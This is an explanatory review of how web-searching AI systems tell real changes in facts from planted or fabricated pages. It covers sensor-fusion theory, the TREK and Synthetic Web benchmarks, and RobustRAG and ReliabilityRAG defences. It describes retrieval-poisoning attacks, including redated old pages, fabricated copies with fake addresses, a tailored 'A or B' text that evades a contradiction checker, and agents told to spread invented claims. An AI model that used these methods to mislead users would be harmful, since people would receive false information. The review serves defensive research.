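Rules that use more of the evidence detect a change faster. For example, the centre can discard the M highest scores, add up the rest and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Discarding the highest scores means a liar gains nothing by sending an enormous signal. In the limit of very rare false alarms, if B honest sources notice the change, this rule is B − M times as fast as waiting for M + 1 separate alarms.

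*Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Huang, Huang and Lin, 2019) proves that no rule can do better than that in the same limit. The shortest possible delay is about log γ / ((B − M)D), where D is the evidence from one honest source. Each liar again cancels one honest source. The table applies this formula to ten sources, assuming that every honest source notices the change at once.

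| Liars among ten sources | Honest sources minus liars | Shortest possible delay, compared with no liars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 2 | 5 times |
| 5 | 0 | No rule works |

A few liars add little to the delay if all the honest sources respond, but they add much more if most of the honest sources are slow. With two liars and eight honest sources, of which only three have noticed the change, B − M is 1 and the shortest possible delay is ten times what it would be with ten honest, responsive sources. If only two have noticed, B − M is 0 and the delay is infinite.

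Protecting against a few false sources can also reduce accuracy very little when nobody attacks. Ren and colleagues calculate this for nine sensors, of which an attacker may control two. They measure a rule by how fast its probability of error falls as readings accumulate, so a higher rate is better. One of their rules reaches the best possible rate with no attack, 2.88, and has a rate of 1.43 under the worst attack, close to the maximum of 1.60. When the readings are equally informative about both states, a single rule can achieve both maximums. The ordinary optimal rule, which adds up the evidence from every sensor, has a rate of zero under attack.

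So the mathematics doesn't imply that every gain in resistance makes a system perform worse in normal use. But Ren and colleagues' sensors measure a state that stays fixed, and their result concerns what happens after a very large number of readings. We can infer little from it about the first hours after a change, when a live-web system may have only two reports.

### Hiding a real change

An attacker may also want the system to keep an old answer. For example, someone who buys a web address that a brand has abandoned would want chatbots to keep recommending the address, and would need to keep news of the brand's move out of their answers.

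One liar can keep ordinary CUSUM from detecting a real change quickly as easily as it can cause a false alarm. In the example with ten sources, the nine honest ones each send a signal of strength 1 after a real change. If the liar sends a signal of strength −9, the total is zero, as it was before the change. The centre then takes an average of 4,403 units of time to raise an alarm, instead of 1.8, according to Bayraktar and Lai's formulas.

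The alarm rules are harder to block, because a liar's silence removes only one possible alarm, but enough silent liars can still stop them. If five of the centre's ten sources may lie, the centre waits for six alarms. Five silent liars would leave only five honest sources, so the sixth alarm would never come. Bayraktar and Lai therefore require that fewer than half of the sources can be liars.

This also limits what a designer can gain by demanding more confirmation. The centre must wait for more than M alarms to stop false ones, but for no more than the number of honest sources that notice a real change, or the liars can block that change by staying silent. Waiting for nine pages out of ten to agree on Brown would make a false update very difficult, but two pages that still named Adams could block the real one indefinitely.

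Huang and colleagues combine the two strategies in what they call the reverse attack. Before the change, the liars send data that look as if it has happened, and afterwards they send data that look as if it has not. In the limit of rare false alarms, no other attack delays detection longer, even one that reacts to what the honest sources send.

On the web, outdated pages make it much easier for an attacker to hide a change. A page from last year that names Adams has the same effect as a silent liar, even though its author told the truth at the time. If most of the search results are old, the attacker may only need to push one or two new pages out of the top ten.

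### The same problem in machine learning

Researchers who train models on continuous streams of data also face both attacks and real changes. For instance, a model that classifies customers' purchases becomes less accurate as tastes change. Researchers call such a change concept drift, and many systems use a drift detector to signal when to retrain the model on recent data.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes valid drift, which reflects a real change in the source of the data, from adversarial drift, which an attacker creates by injecting false data. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors can't tell the two apart because they measure how much the new data differ from the old, not what the new data contain. An attacker can therefore make a model adapt to a change that never happened,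 or inject contrary data during a real change to slow or cancel the adaptation.

They also separate attacks by how consistent the false examples are with each other. Scattered false examples look like noise, and an outlier filter may catch some of them. They can slow the response to a real change but will not trigger a false one. An attacker who knows the data well can instead inject a coherent set of examples that looks like a new pattern. An outlier filter will miss this set, and it can trigger a false adaptation. A single odd page about company X is like the scattered examples, while a planted press release with matching news reports is like the coherent set.

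Korycki and Krawczyk point out that experts can label only a small part of a data stream by hand, so adversarial examples use up their time even when the experts recognise every one. A live-web system that sent each disputed answer to a human editor would have the same problem.

Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector, a small neural network that learns what the current data look like and measures how badly it reconstructs new data. They expect it to separate valid drift from attacks partly because valid drift should take up a growing share of the stream, while attacks should come periodically and usually make up a small share. This assumption is reasonable for a stream with thousands of contributors, but weaker for a search about company X, where a real change may begin with two pages in ten and an attacker can supply two pages or six.

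### How well does the theory fit the web?

The argument about M liars applies directly to web pages, because its only assumption is that an attacker can write what an honest source would write. The formulas for delay apply to web pages much less well.

They assume that waiting brings fresh evidence. A noisy sensor sends a new reading every second, and the errors average out. A web page that names Brown today will name Brown tomorrow, whether or not Brown has the job. If a system read the same false page every day and added it to a CUSUM score each time, the score would eventually pass any threshold. A live-web system should therefore count new, independent reports rather than days, and many facts have very few such reports. Honest pages also respond to a change at different times, whereas Bayraktar and Lai's sources all respond at once. For both reasons, their figures of 1.8 and 36 units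 can't be converted into days for a chatbot.

**Pages copy each other.** Fellouris and colleagues assume that honest sources make their mistakes independently. But if one false press release about Brown fools three honest news sites, four pages report the appointment, and a rule that protects against one liar will accept it. A system could treat all copies of a report as one source, much like Bayraktar and Lai's groups, where a liar can spoil only its own group. But a real appointment often starts with one press release too, so the rule would also reject the true report until somebody confirmed it independently. The system would also have to work out which pages copied which, and scammers who write their own corroborating pages, like those behind the false airline numbers, have a reason to make them look unrelated.

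**An attacker can add sources.** In the sensor models, the number of sources is fixed, and the attacker has to take some of them over. On the web, an attacker can write new ones with little effort, as the invented hot-dog championship showed. If a system waits for M + 1 pages, an attack can still succeed, but the attacker needs M + 1 pages that the search engine will return. Getting a page into the results is usually harder than writing it. However, if the system keeps only the top ten results, each false page that gets in also pushes a genuine one out. Six planted pages leave only four genuine ones, so a defence that trusts the majority will accept the false claim.

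All these rules need an upper limit, M, on the number of liars. Nobody knows what that number is, and Fellouris and colleagues leave the user to choose it. An attack succeeds if the limit is too low, and real changes are blocked if it is too high. With ten pages, the highest workable limit is four, which means waiting for five honest pages to report a change. Many changes will never get that much coverage, and if only four of the ten pages ever mention Brown, the system never updates. When a small shop changes its phone number, its own website may be the only page that ever lists the new one, and then even a limit of one blocks the update permanently. A sensible limit would have to depend on the question.

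Over time, a system might learn which sources publish falsehoods. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a method for sensors in which the centre counts how often each sensor's reports disagree with the centre's decisions, and drops sensors that disagree too often. This is risky when the truth changes, because the first honest site to name Brown disagrees with the system's answer until the system updates. A site that is usually first with the news would therefore build up a bad record. A new site has no record at all, whether it belongs to an attacker or to the shop that has just moved.

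Sources that an attacker cannot control would help more. Ren and colleagues show that if the centre has even one sensor that it can identify as secure, the probability of error keeps falling as readings come in, even when every other sensor sends false readings. If enough of the ordinary sensors are already honest, the secure one adds no further protection. The nearest equivalent for company X would be its own website or an official register. But a secure sensor in this model always responds to the current state of the world, whereas a company's website may be out of date, as the article on PayPal's own site was.

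## How well do current models sort new, outdated and fabricated pages?

No system can tell a real change from a perfect imitation of one just by reading the pages, but most misleading pages contain clues. They have old dates or odd web addresses, answer a slightly different question, or make claims that no other page supports. Several research groups have tested how well language models use these clues.

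### Outdated pages

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of outdated pages built from changes to Wikipedia. The researchers compared monthly copies to find sentences that editors had altered. A small language model then separated changes of fact from changes of wording, with 96.8% accuracy. For each change of fact, another model wrote a question with one current and one outdated answer. The researchers used 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 questions to test three models from 2024.

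Each prompt mixed a passage containing the current answer with other passages. It also included today's date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. The table compares prompts of seven passages in which the other six are either all irrelevant or include one that supports the outdated answer. Where the percentages don't add up to 100, the model answered that it was unsure in the remaining cases.

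| Model | Six irrelevant passages | One outdated and five irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 92.6% right, 4.6% wrong | 79.8% right, 15.9% wrong |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 86.9% right, 6.0% wrong | 70.0% right, 20.8% wrong |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | 74.9% right, 4.6% wrong | 54.3% right, 20.9% wrong |

A single outdated passage more than tripled each model's wrong answers, even though the prompt also contained the current answer. Irrelevant passages did much less harm. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by less than half a percentage point.

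The order of the passages also affected accuracy. When the prompt held only the current passage and the outdated one, Llama-3.1-70B got 90.1% right with the newer passage first and 75.1% with it last. Qwen-2.5-7B did better with the newer passage last (70.0%) than first (42.1%). The dates were visible in both orders, so a model that compared them would have scored the same each time.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep outdated pages out of the search results. When their search engine ranked pages by relevance alone, the top five results included an outdated page for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. When it also penalized older pages, the share of questions with an outdated page fell to 49.5%, but the share with a current page, which the model needed, also fell to 70.2%.

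The outdated passages in this test are mostly earlier versions of the same Wikipedia article, so they closely resemble the current versions. Outdated pages on the open web come from many different sites and vary far more.

### When the newest page is wrong

Hu and colleagues found that HoH is one of two tests that reward a model for simply picking the newest page, so a high score on it is hard to interpret. Low scores are still informative, because the three models often chose the older answer even though they had the dates and an instruction to prefer recent information.

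Hu and colleagues published TREK, a harder set of tests, in October 2026. It uses 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing collections. FreshQA supplied 49 general questions that require combining several facts, and InfoDeepSeek supplied 31 that require a series of searches. The other 64 came from SealQA, for which experts revised each question until leading models consistently failed it.

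In the first test, models searched the open web. GPT-5.4 did best, with 70.1% of its answers correct, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 85.7% on the FreshQA questions but only 54.7% on the SealQA ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. SealQA selected questions that models tended to get wrong, so none of these percentages estimates how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use.

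GPT-5.4's score depended heavily on the search tool. It scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, 41.0% with Tavily (a commercial service) and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The last two scores are lower than the 48.6% it got with no search, so some of the pages it found with those tools apparently led it away from answers it would have got right unaided.

Hu and colleagues then examined why the two best systems failed. They checked whether each search had returned the evidence needed for the answer. They also gave the model only the right pages and, if it now answered correctly, added back the other pages it had retrieved. If it then failed, those other pages had presumably caused the error.

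The search had missed necessary evidence in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures. In 88.9% of its failures, the model still gave a wrong answer when it had the right pages. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 23.1% and 100%. The two groups of failures overlap because a search can miss a page that the model would have misused anyway. Most errors occurred because conflicting pages distracted the models, so better search alone would not fix most of them.

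Some of the answer keys had also gone out of date. Before tracing the failures, Hu and colleagues set aside cases where the key was wrong. In 76% of those cases, the fact had changed since the key was written, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported the key's answer.

### Adding fabricated pages

Results on the open web change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also ran a test with fixed sets of pages. The true pages were always included. The misleading ones, usually between 15 and 20 per question, came from four groups:

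- Outdated pages were real pages that had once been correct.
- Near-miss pages were real pages that answered a slightly different question, like the page about artists in the Grammy example. Hu and colleagues preferred ones newer than the true page.
- Republished pages were outdated pages with a new date.
- Fabricated pages were copies of a true page in which a language model had changed as little as possible to support a wrong answer.

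The republished and fabricated pages had invented web addresses such as totally-real-news.info, which should have made them easy to distrust.

| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| True and outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| True, outdated and near-miss | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| All of these, plus republished and fabricated | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
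| The same pages with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini answered 102 of the 144 questions correctly from the true pages alone. It got nine of those wrong when outdated pages were added. When the mixture included fabricated and republished pages and the page addresses were hidden, it answered only 49 correctly. Every mixture had a similar number of misleading pages, so their number doesn't explain the drop. In a separate check, neither raising the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 nor moving the true page within the prompt made a clear difference to GPT-5.4-mini's results.

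Scores when page addresses are hidden should be interpreted with care, because a fabricated page may differ from the true page only in its answer. Those two pages alone give no basis for choosing, so the model has to work out from the remaining pages which answer fits. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could identify the right answer to every one, but Hu and colleagues concede that a few others may be impossible to answer.

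Their prompt may also have made republished pages more misleading. They told the model that the documents would conflict because the fact changes over time, and that it should use the dates to find the latest value that still held. They didn't warn it that a date might be false. A model that followed these instructions closely would tend to choose an old claim with a new date. So some of the lost accuracy may come from the prompt, and a warning about false dates might recover it.

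### Dates and web addresses

Hu and colleagues tested how much models rely on dates and web domains by swapping these details between true and misleading pages and leaving the text unchanged. Swapping dates between true and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping domains between true and fabricated pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The researchers conclude that models judge pages more by surface signals than by content.

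That conclusion is a little harsh. A date is good evidence about which of two reports is current, so swapping the dates would also mislead a careful person. The same person would hesitate to believe a true report from totally-real-news.info. We should expect accuracy to drop for any reader who uses dates and sources sensibly, and the test had no human group to show how large the drop should be.

TREK's results show how much an attacker could gain by controlling a page's date and address. Anyone can put a new date on an old page, and a scammer can register an address that looks respectable. GPT-5.4-mini scored 43.1% with addresses visible, but the fake pages in TREK have obviously suspicious addresses. It would probably have scored lower if those addresses had been plausible.

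### Asking the model to filter first

GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B did better when Hu and colleagues split the task into two steps. The model first read all the pages and removed any that were irrelevant, outdated or untrustworthy, then answered the question from the rest.

With fabricated pages present and addresses visible, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. With addresses hidden, it raised both scores to 43.1%. So these models can recognise many bad pages when asked to, but use that ability less when asked only for an answer.

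When the mixture contained only true, outdated and near-miss pages, filtering slightly lowered both scores, from 55.6% to 52.8% and from 61.8% to 58.3%. These drops are four and five questions out of 144 and could be due to chance. If they are real, filtering does some harm when nobody is attacking, presumably because it sometimes discards a page the model needs.

It is unclear whether filtering harmed GLM-4.7-Flash, because Hu and colleagues report conflicting scores. In their main results, the model's score falls with filtering from 34.8% to 19.8% when addresses are visible, and from 28.6% to 18.9% when they are hidden. But their detailed results give filtered scores of 41.4% and 36.4% for the same two tests, which would be improvements. The model's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 144, so different scores may cover different subsets of the questions.

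Two other methods gave little or no protection. One ranked pages by relevance and recency, but a republished page can easily score well on both. The other had the model list the answer each page supported and then compare them. When the pages were fabricated and their addresses were visible, GPT-5.4-mini scored 40.3% with ranking and 35.4% with comparing answers, both below the 43.1% it scored with no defence.

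TREK has 144 questions, enough to detect large effects, such as the damage from fabricated pages, but not small ones. Programs and language models made the false pages, and human attackers may write different ones. Hu and colleagues left the larger models out of the test with fixed pages because running it could cost nearly $900 per model. GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller version of a model that newer ones have replaced, so its scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

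### One false article at the top of the results

The models in TREK's fixed test could not look for more evidence. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) let models search without limit but put a false article at the top of the first set of results.

Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to write four small imaginary webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The organisations, laws and events are invented, so a model cannot answer from stored knowledge. Each true claim appears in several independent articles, while the planted false claim usually appears only once. Shah and Ozgur asked 587 questions ten times each, with and without the planted article. The models were prompted to be sceptical and compare sources, and could run up to 100 rounds of searches and page reads.

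| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| **o3** | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| **o1** | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| **o4-mini** | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| **o1-mini** | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two models could hardly do the task, so only the first four models' results are useful for judging the attack. All four lost most of their correct answers. On 50 questions from one of the imaginary webs, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. This sample is small, but it shows that the questions were answerable.

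The models searched little more when a false article contradicted the true ones. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 searches and page reads per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. In some runs it read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false answer. The models' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell sharply. In one example, GPT-4o searched once, read only the planted article, and reported 90% confidence in its answer.

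In that example, at least four articles give the maximum fine under an imaginary law as $2.5 million. The planted article is written as news of a change. It gives the maximum as $8.7 million and explains that the lower figure comes from a draft that legislators amended shortly before passing it.

Synthetic Web contains no true reports of this kind. In every question the widely repeated answer is right and the lone contradiction is false, so a model could score very well by always following the majority. The test measures whether a model resists a planted claim, but not whether a model that does so would also miss real news. Shah and Ozgur also tested the false article only in the top position, where it probably does the most harm.

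Models are even easier to mislead when no page contradicts the false claim. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up groups of AI agents that could exchange messages, keep notes and search a shared imitation web. Some agents had instructions to promote an invented claim, and any other agent that accepted the claim then published an article supporting it. Across ten models, up to 96.0% of the agents without such instructions accepted the claim.

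Acceptance barely declined after the promoters stopped, because their articles and the other agents' notes remained. Countermeasures reduced acceptance from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%. Targeted refutations and corrections worked better than general warnings, but no countermeasure removed the false belief completely. An agent that has accepted a false claim may therefore resist the true report that corrects it, much as the chatbot kept naming Germain after his invented championship.

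### Do models reject true news that contradicts what they learned?

A model might also dismiss an accurate report as false because it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Most experiments on stored knowledge instead test whether a false passage can change a correct answer.

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) put 100 questions about common misconceptions to GPT-4o, which answered 74 correctly with no passages. Yigit-Sert then repeated those 74 questions with three passages each and counted how many answers became wrong.

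| False passages out of three | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 28 of 74 |
| One | 31 of 74 |
| Two | 34 of 74 |
| Three | 42 of 74 |

The first row is surprising because GPT-4o lost 28 correct answers even though none of the passages was deliberately false. An automatic search had picked these passages from Wikipedia, so some of them were probably incomplete or irrelevant. When one passage was replaced with a false one, GPT-4o lost only three more correct answers. An experimenter who tested only false passages would have blamed them for all 42 errors, even though 28 errors occurred without them.

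These facts had not changed, so the experiment cannot show how models treat news. Walters and colleagues ran the closest direct test, using 225 facts that changed after the models' training and no planted false pages. They gave seven model configurations the same ten search results, always including a page with the current answer. The models correctly answered between 85.8% and 95.4% of the simple questions they attempted. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.5% with its own web search, compared with 23.3% without search.

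When a search returns the right page and nobody is attacking, recent models usually give up outdated answers from their stored knowledge. The failures were concentrated in certain subjects. When openly available models answered sports questions without opening a page, 20.2% of their answers were out of date.

When a model gave an outdated answer, it often cited a page that contradicted that answer. Walters and colleagues found this in 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers, compared with 6 of 694 attached to current ones. The system already had the evidence for the change, or could have reached it with one click, but didn't use it in the answer.

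Some of these errors may occur because models lose track of the task. In one exercise, models had to find the single outdated line in a list of otherwise true statements. Repeating the full instructions after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures. The reminders probably would not have helped in those 41 cases if the models had rejected the new pages as false.

Models may do worse in ordinary chats than in the tests by Walters and colleagues, which usually required each answer to end with a fixed line, such as a verdict that a claim was accurate, inaccurate or impossible to verify. Luna endorsed outdated claims 17.5 points less often with this line than without it, and people who chat with Luna don't normally ask for one.

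The models in this study judged current claims as well as outdated ones, but the main error rates combine several tasks, so they don't show how often a model called a true new claim false. Most of the changes were also mundane, such as football transfers and company accounts. A model might accept those easily and still reject news of the capture of a president. ChatGPT denied that event, but it had probably not searched, so its denial doesn't settle whether a model would reject such news after reading it.

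### Answers that change when the facts have not

A system can also change its answer for no good reason. In *Same Agent, Different Answers* (August 2026), Ning and Li measured how often this happens when the collection of pages grows. They used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set. They kept the model, prompt and search method the same, and let the system search first one-seventh of a fixed collection of web pages and then all of it.

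Language models often give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed, so Ning and Li asked each question twice with the small collection of pages and twice with the large one. Answers disagreed in meaning in 10.9% of pairs from the same collection and 21.1% of pairs with one answer from each collection. The extra pages account for the difference of about 10 points. For 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small collection and a different answer both times with the large one.

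Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. In 800 comparisons of an earlier and a later answer, 46 stopped matching the official answer and 34 started to match it, so these changes largely cancelled out. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

All the pages came from one frozen collection, so no real-world event caused these changes in the answers. Some changes were still improvements. For example, when asked who plays a character in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system answered that it didn't know with the small collection but named the actress with the large one. Other questions were ambiguous, and their answers changed only because the new pages favoured a different reading. On 200 questions from a trivia collection, the extra pages changed far fewer answers, about 2 points beyond the ordinary variation.

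The system in this audit was fairly weak. It scored slightly higher on both collections without search, so a better search engine might have produced steadier answers. Ning and Li also did not repeat a search over time, which would show what happens as real pages appear and disappear.

The audit still matters for measuring how systems respond to news. Suppose a tester asks about company X before and after a new chief executive takes over, and the answer changes. The news may have caused the change, or the search may have returned different pages. To tell which, the tester would have to ask each question several times and include similar companies that kept the same chief executive. Tests of attacks need the same care, because a wrong answer after a false page appears is not always due to that page.

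### What these tests leave out

None of these experiments measures update delay. They give a model one set of pages, or let it search at one point in time, and then grade the answer. A model that does well once dozens of pages report a change may do badly on the first morning, when only two do. To measure the delay, researchers would have to ask the same question repeatedly, from before the change until the system gives the new answer, and record which pages were available each time.

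They also don't measure how the same model treats true and false news about the same facts. TREK comes closest, because it puts fabricated pages next to the true, current one. But it reports only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish missing a real change from accepting a falsehood.

A paired test would separate these errors. For each of 100 companies, the tester would prepare a few early reports of a real new chief executive and an equal number of false reports in the same style, then show the model one set at a time alongside the older pages. Suppose a hypothetical model accepts 90 of the real changes and 80 of the false ones. It would look quick to adapt if tested only on the real changes, and easy to fool if tested only on the false ones. The two results together would show that it can barely distinguish real changes from false ones.

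The studies also lag behind current models. The most recent model in any of them is GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three versions, which Walters and colleagues chose for its low cost and did not test on planted pages. The evidence on fabricated pages comes from older or smaller models, so we can't use it to estimate how often the strongest systems of late 2026 would make either error.

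## What do defences that judge one set of search results do to new facts?

Language models handle conflicting pages poorly when they read them all at once, so several research groups have built procedures that limit any one page's influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues compare RADAR with four of them: RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, AstuteRAG and InstructRAG. Each judges a single set of search results and keeps no record of earlier ones. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG are consensus defences, which rely on the pages that agree with most of the others. This protects a correct answer from a few planted pages, but when a fact changes, it can also cause the system to reject the first true reports and keep the outdated answer.

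### Answering from each page separately

An ordinary RAG system puts all ten retrieved pages into one prompt, where a single planted instruction can control the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question ten times, each time from one page alone. A planted page can then spoil only one of the ten answers. If a page doesn't address the question, the model replies "I don't know" and the system ignores that reply.

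The system then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to combine because a program that compares strings would treat "Adams" and "The chief executive is Adams" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues offer two methods for this.

The first extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops any keyword whose count is below

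μ = min(0.2n, 3),

where n is the number of pages that gave an answer. The model writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the pages again.

The second method works while the model writes its answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. RobustRAG collects these probabilities separately for each page, then adds up each token's probabilities across the pages. For short answers, it writes the token with the highest total. One page can add at most 1 to any token's total, however forceful its text.

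Developers can also put several pages in each group instead of one, up to a single group of ten, which would be ordinary RAG. With one page per group and no attack, the second method lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, by seven points on RealTimeQA, a set of questions about the news. Groups of three removed that loss but weakened the protection, because a planted page then spoils a larger share of the answers.

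### What a certificate guarantees

RobustRAG comes with a robustness certificate, a proof that the answer to a given test question stays correct whatever an attacker writes on up to k′ planted pages and wherever those pages rank. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and every detail of the defence. This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate, because a cleverer attack than those tested might succeed more often.

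The majority vote shows how the proof works. Suppose all ten pages name Adams. If k′ planted pages enter the top ten, they push out the k′ lowest-ranked honest pages, leaving 10 − k′ votes for Adams and at most k′ for any other name. Adams still wins six to four against four planted pages, but five could produce a tie, so the certificate covers up to four. In general, the leading answer's margin among the remaining honest pages has to be larger than k′.

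Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that have such a proof. With Mistral-7B, ten pages and one planted page, it was 71% on a multiple-choice version of RealTimeQA, compared with 81% accuracy without an attack. On the open-ended version, the keyword method got 71% right without an attack, but its certified accuracy was only 38%. Some of that gap probably comes from pages that don't address the question. If five or fewer pages give an answer, the threshold μ is at most 1, so a single planted keyword passes it.

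The tester needs the correct answer and a set of clean pages to compute a certificate. Someone who asks a live question has neither, so they can't tell whether that question is among the 38%.

### A true report is also a possible planted text

The certificate covers every text that could appear on the extra pages, and a true report is one of those texts. If no four planted pages can change the answer from Adams, then four true reports of Brown's appointment can't change it either. This follows directly from the definition, under four conditions:

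- The certificate has to hold for this question, which requires enough of the other pages to keep repeating the old answer.
- No more than k′ pages report the change. Beyond that number the certificate guarantees nothing in either direction.
- The reports are on new pages that push out the lowest-ranked old ones. If the owners of old pages edit them instead, each edit takes a vote from Adams and gives one to Brown, so blocking k′ edits requires a margin of more than 2k′ among the original ten.
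- The defence uses only information that an attacker could control. RobustRAG's certificate assumes that this includes the text and the ranking. A defence that gave extra weight to company X's own website could accept a change announced there and still reject the same text elsewhere.

A majority vote among ten pages that all answer the question switches to Brown only when six of them name Brown. In the earlier invented timetable, the fifth honest page about the appointment appeared 30 days after the change, so the vote would at best be tied at that point.

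RobustRAG's keyword method can accept a new fact more readily than that. When all ten pages give an answer, the threshold μ is 2, so two pages that name Brown are enough to keep the name on the list. The model then chooses between "Adams" and "Brown", which are listed alphabetically without counts or the pages themselves. It may well choose Adams because of its stored knowledge. Two true reports therefore have some chance of changing the answer, but so do two planted ones, and no certificate can cover two planted pages at this threshold. Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds raise certified accuracy but also remove more honest keywords.

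### Finding the largest set of pages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each page. A small language model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of pages in which no two answers conflict. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. The main model then reads the chosen pages together and answers the question.

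ReliabilityRAG does better on long answers than RobustRAG's keyword method because the model writes its final answer from whole pages, not just keywords. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote short biographies with no attack under way, they scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with the keyword method.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is exactly the honest pages if fewer than half the pages are planted, the small model detects every contradiction without false alarms, and the honest pages all agree. The honest pages then form a consistent set containing more than half the pages. A consistent set that includes a planted page can't include any honest one, so it must be smaller. A second theorem allows the small model to make some mistakes, but only if at most a fifth of the pages are planted. The chance of choosing a planted page then shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows.

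The assumption that honest pages agree fails when a fact changes. If eight honest pages still name Adams and two honest pages name Brown, ReliabilityRAG keeps the eight and discards the two. The chosen set contains no planted page, so the defence has succeeded by Shen and colleagues' definition of robustness, but the user gets the wrong name.

A real change also makes an attack easier because it can split the honest pages. Suppose three name Adams, three name Brown, and an attacker plants four that name Clark. The Clark pages are then the largest consistent set. If all six honest pages had agreed, they would have outnumbered the planted ones.

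Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have no single consistent majority. They suggest a future version could look for several large sets and either describe each view or ask the user a question. For company X, the system could answer that most pages name Adams but two recent ones name Brown. That answer would be useful whether or not the recent pages were right.

New reports might also get through in the way that a tailored attack did when Shen and colleagues tested it. They planted text that made the model answer "A or B", where A was correct, because the small model rarely treats that as contradicting "A". When the planted page ranked first among fifty results, it was included in the chosen set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the main model usually picked the answer that the other pages supported. An honest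 page that produced the answer "Adams until May, then Brown" might pass the same check, and the main model would then at least receive the new report. Shen and colleagues did not test this.

### How ranking can help

In the method described so far, ranking only breaks ties. Shen and colleagues also propose a version for longer lists of results, in which ranking affects which pages the model reads. Each page gets a weight that falls by 10% with each step down the ranking. The system draws two pages at random according to these weights, has the model answer from that pair, and repeats this 20 times. It then looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers.

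A page near the top has much more influence under this version. In a test with Mistral-7B and 50 results, an attack succeeded about 22% of the time when it was placed first and about 1% when it was placed last. A true report in first place would presumably gain influence too.

This helps only if the search engine tends to rank true reports above planted ones. Shen and colleagues think it does, because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting people who try to manipulate rankings. Xiang and colleagues think attackers can manipulate both rankings and dates, and their defence uses neither. Whether true reports rank higher probably depends on how many established sites compete for the top places.

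### Eight old pages and two new ones

Return to company X on 1 June, when eight of the ten pages name Adams and two name Brown. All ten address the question.

Plain reading, in which the model sees all ten pages together, follows no fixed rule. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, found that false documents on health questions did less damage when accurate ones were also present, so the eight pages should have some effect. As a rough figure, we can assume the model answers "Brown" 57% of the time, the success rate that Chen and colleagues measured when one false page was at the top of ten results.

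A majority vote gives Adams, and so does the largest consistent set. For a rule that depends on rank, add up the weights of the pages behind each name and choose the heavier side, a variant that Shen and colleagues mention but do not test. If weights fall by 10% per place and the new pages rank first and second, Brown's share is

(1 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 1.9 / 6.51 = 29%.

Adams still wins. If weights fall by 30% per place, Brown's share rises to 52% and Brown wins.

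| How the system combines the pages | Its answer | If Brown was really appointed | If the two pages are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain reading** | Brown, an assumed 57% of the time | Right 57% of the time | Right 43% of the time |
| **Majority vote** | Adams | Wrong | Right |
| **Largest consistent set** | Adams | Wrong | Right |
| **Weights fall by 10%, new pages ranked first and second** | Adams | Wrong | Right |
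| **Weights fall by 30%, new pages ranked first and second** | Brown | Right | Wrong |
| **Weights fall by 30%, new pages ranked ninth and tenth** | Adams | Wrong | Right |

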